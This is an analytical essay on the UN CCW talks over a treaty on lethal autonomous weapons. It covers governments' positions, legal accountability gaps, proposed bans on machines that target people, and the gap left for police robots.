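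The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled for a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports it as "develop", while UN officials say "elaborate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group is to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

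Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit. The new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than elements of one, but the group still works by consensus, so the states that weakened the September report can weaken its successor or block it.

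The CCW's record gives little reason for optimism. Its parties last restricted a type of weapon in the mid-1990s, when they banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on mines. The Guardian says the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though this overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

### Where the governments stand

*Russia* sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies and that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form it takes. He also claimed that lethal autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with IHL.

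*The United States* helped to draft the 2019 principles and praised the September report, but it has opposed a fixed standard of human control. American delegates said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. They want the group to explain in detail how existing rules apply, and asked for a multi-year mandate with subgroups for legal and technical questions. In November the United States hesitated to accept a binding treaty, though its delegates said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

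*China* told the September meeting that it supports the continued development of rules and wants a mandate acceptable to everyone. In November, the Guardian listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This is consistent with the defence ministry's statement in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. But the practical effect of a protocol would depend largely on which weapons it covered. In a 2018 position paper, China counted a weapon as a LAWS only if nobody could stop it after activation, which would have excluded any robot with a working off switch. China joined the consensus on the September characterisation, which has no such condition.

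The positions of *Britain, France and Germany* are less clear. The Guardian lists all three among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reports that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France told the September meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and both France and Germany signed the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, in which 44 states said they were ready to negotiate. A government can be willing to negotiate while hoping for a political declaration, which would explain part of the contradiction. Britain did not sign the paper. In September it asked for a mandate with broad support and did not mention negotiations.

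The states seeking a treaty disagree about how much to compromise. Austria says more discussion without a clear aim will solve nothing. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Panama suggested that the group should meet for no more than five days if it merely repeated its old work. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report is not a step towards a treaty. India favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. In November, Israel also opposed the plan for binding rules.

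### Does existing law suffice?

Nobody in the talks disputes that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including new ones, and opponents of a treaty start their argument there. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. A weapon that attacks only warships far out at sea, for example, is unlikely to mistake a civilian for a target. The rule therefore prohibits some uses and permits others, as it does for artillery.

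Supporters of a treaty reply that armies will disagree about where those limits lie. International humanitarian law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how many square kilometres a machine may search for targets or how many hours may pass before someone checks the area again. Lawyers already disagree about automatic fire in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Austria fears that each country will develop its own interpretation.

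The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the user of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know these things cannot easily judge proportionality. Existing law already prohibits such an attack if its effects are out of control, as defenders of that law can point out, but it leaves the commander to decide alone, before the attack, how much uncertainty is acceptable.

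The American proposal to spell out how existing rules apply would address part of this objection without a treaty. It would work best for armies that already want to comply. A binding protocol could not force an army to obey, but it would give other states stronger grounds to complain if it didn't.

### Fewer errors or no judgement

A serious argument supports Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with IHL. A machine doesn't panic, seek revenge or fire to save its own life. People make terrible mistakes in combat, as the Ranger platoon in Afghanistan did when it fired on the wrong location. If a robot made fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

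The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Engineers can test how well a machine detects people against thousands of labelled images, but they have no such set of correct answers for proportionality, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan. A commander can make part of the proportionality judgement before the mission, but somebody has to make it again if, for example, a school bus stops beside the target.

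A lower error rate may also fail to reduce deaths, because an army that no longer risks its own soldiers may fight more often. In a hypothetical case, soldiers wrongly shoot someone in 2 of every 100 engagements and robots do so in 1. If the army fights three times as often with robots, they would cause 3 wrongful shootings in 300 engagements, where soldiers would have caused 2 in 100. Real figures would have to come from trials that include civilians, surrendering soldiers and wounded people, and the public record of ground robots in Ukraine contains no such results.

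Both sides could accept this kind of evidence as a condition for fielding a weapon. Removing "reliable" from the September report makes that less likely, because the word would have given states a reason to demand test results.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Governments agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes this principle but argues that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Otherwise commanders would be nominally responsible for events they could neither foresee nor prevent.

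The law already covers the easier cases. A commander who deliberately sends a robot to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as if he had used a rifle. If he sends it into a crowded market knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, he can be guilty of an indiscriminate attack. His state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation, even if no individual is guilty.

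A gap in criminal responsibility arises when a robot kills someone through an error nobody expected. The International Criminal Court generally convicts people only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The programmer knew nothing about the attack and the commander had been told that the robot worked, so neither is likely to meet that test. A superior can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a robot can't commit a crime.

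Supporters of autonomous weapons may reply that the same is true of ordinary accidents, and that it would be odd to hold robots to a stricter standard than missiles. Nobody meant to kill the two airmen when an American Patriot crew shot down a British jet in 2003, and the law does not treat every death in war as someone's crime.

This reply is persuasive for a single accident, but only if investigators can find out what happened. If the robot kept a record of what it detected, which rule it applied and what the supervisor saw, a court could distinguish a careless commander from a defective sensor. Without that record, the accident could be blamed on either. This traceability is therefore important to the accountability argument, but it was one of the terms the group deleted. The December draft required effective internal investigations, but in den Bosch later cut the corresponding paragraph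 to what he called its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

### A ban on machines that target people

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots propose similar treaties. Both would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would also prohibit those whose effects users cannot predict, and Stop Killer Robots those that people cannot meaningfully control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal with restrictions. A ship's gun could still shoot down missiles, but the Super aEgis II could not fire at a person in automatic mode.

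One argument for treating people differently from missiles is that lawful human targets are harder to recognise. A missile has a characteristic speed and shape, and it cannot surrender. The two Russians who held out a cardboard sign in the Kharkiv region changed from targets to protected persons within moments, but they would have looked almost the same to a thermal camera. Many campaigners also find it degrading for a machine to kill a person on the basis of sensor data, and better sensors would not remove that objection.

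Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can point out that most military vehicles have people inside. A machine that attacks tanks kills their crews, and one of them may be trying to surrender. The ban would therefore prevent fewer killings by machines than its wording suggests. It would also stop an army from using an automatic gun where there are no civilians. It would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a gun that recognises trucks into one that recognises people.

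The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that the distinction is workable. It bans mines that explode because of a person's presence or contact, but allows mines that only a vehicle sets off. States have argued about sensitive anti-vehicle mines that a person can also trigger, but most of the rule is clear enough to follow. The treaty also shows the limits of a ban, since Russia never joined and several European countries have recently left because they feel threatened by Russia.

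A ban is therefore workable for states that want one. The UN human rights office warns that without a ban, weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals. A treaty wouldn't bind criminal gangs, but it would reduce the number of manufacturers and arsenals they could get such weapons from.

### A patrol robot in war

The draft rules leave out many armed robots. For example, a wheeled robot with a machine gun may guard an ammunition depot during a war and drive its route by itself, but it is not a lethal autonomous weapon system if it cannot choose a target or fire without an operator. Ordinary international humanitarian law governs its use, and the Geneva rules add no requirements. The same applies to the machine-gun robots in Ukraine whose operators select every target.

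A robot that selects an intruder and fires unless a supervisor stops it appears to be a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), because it can complete the attack without intervention, even if someone is watching.

The exception for specific groups is harder to apply. A guard who marks four soldiers cutting the fence has chosen the targets himself, so the robot may stay outside the definition even if it decides when to shoot each of them. It would still have to make difficult decisions, such as distinguishing the four from a villager who runs up to see what is happening, or detecting that one of the soldiers has dropped his weapon.

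Under the limits in the December draft, a commander might let a robot classed as a LAWS fire only inside the fence, between midnight and 4 a.m., and at no more than two people before it stops and requests instructions. If its software misidentified a repair crew of six, the last limit would save four of them but not the first two. Limits like these remained in the draft on 1 September, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the later cuts.

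Another measure in the December draft, that states should restrict the use of LAWS to "military objects", might have mattered more. If "objects" excludes people, the robot could fire at a vehicle or a drone but never at an intruder. The draft does not settle this, and because the wording was "should", an army could have read it the narrower way without breaking any rule. The September report is not binding either.

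### Police robots fall outside

The Geneva rules do not apply to the same robot when it guards a railway station in peacetime, even if it selects and shoots people by itself. This gap is in the convention itself and predates the cuts made in September. When the parties extended the CCW to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. Mentioning human rights law in the report would have helped in places such as occupied territory, where soldiers do police work during a conflict, but it would not have brought a city police force under the convention.

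Rules made for war don't automatically apply to policing, and the rules for the two sometimes differ sharply. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it. A ball-shaped police robot that released tear gas in a shopping street could therefore be legal, even though using the same robot on a battlefield would not be. Human rights law still limits what police may do with such a robot, but no treaty deals specifically with robots that use force in policing.

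The UN General Assembly could take up the subject. It includes all 193 member states and can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three countries had blocked consensus. Its consultations in May 2025 had separate sessions on humanitarian, ethical, technological and security questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A treaty negotiated there could cover police as well as soldiers if its sponsors included them. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers already urge states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. South Africa, South Korea and India warn that this would divide the effort, and the main military powers might stay away. The objection about dividing the effort is weaker for police robots, since the CCW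 has no work on them that a second forum could duplicate.

Human rights bodies could act without a new treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee has rejected the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies, and it could extend that position to arrests, border checks and less-lethal weapons. The UN human rights office could replace "should" with "shall" in the provisions on human control in its 2019 guidance. A future UN crime congress could add principles on robots to the Basic Principles on police firearms. None of these texts would bind a police force directly, but courts could draw on them.

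Regional rules can have more force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers public authorities, including police, but exempts national defence. It sets general duties to protect human rights but has no rule on weapons, though a separate protocol could add one. The European Union restricts how police use face recognition but has no equivalent rule for a robot's shock device. It requires licences to export some electric-shock weapons to police abroad and could extend that requirement to robots that carry them.

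National and local lawmakers can act fastest. The Massachusetts bill would ban using a robot to restrain a person, and San Francisco has already banned robots from using deadly force. Neither measure depends on whether the robot chooses its own target, so lawmakers don't have to wait for the Geneva talks to define "autonomous". These measures protect only the people who live there. People elsewhere would have to rely on the general rules on police force, and on a court's willingness to apply them to a machine.
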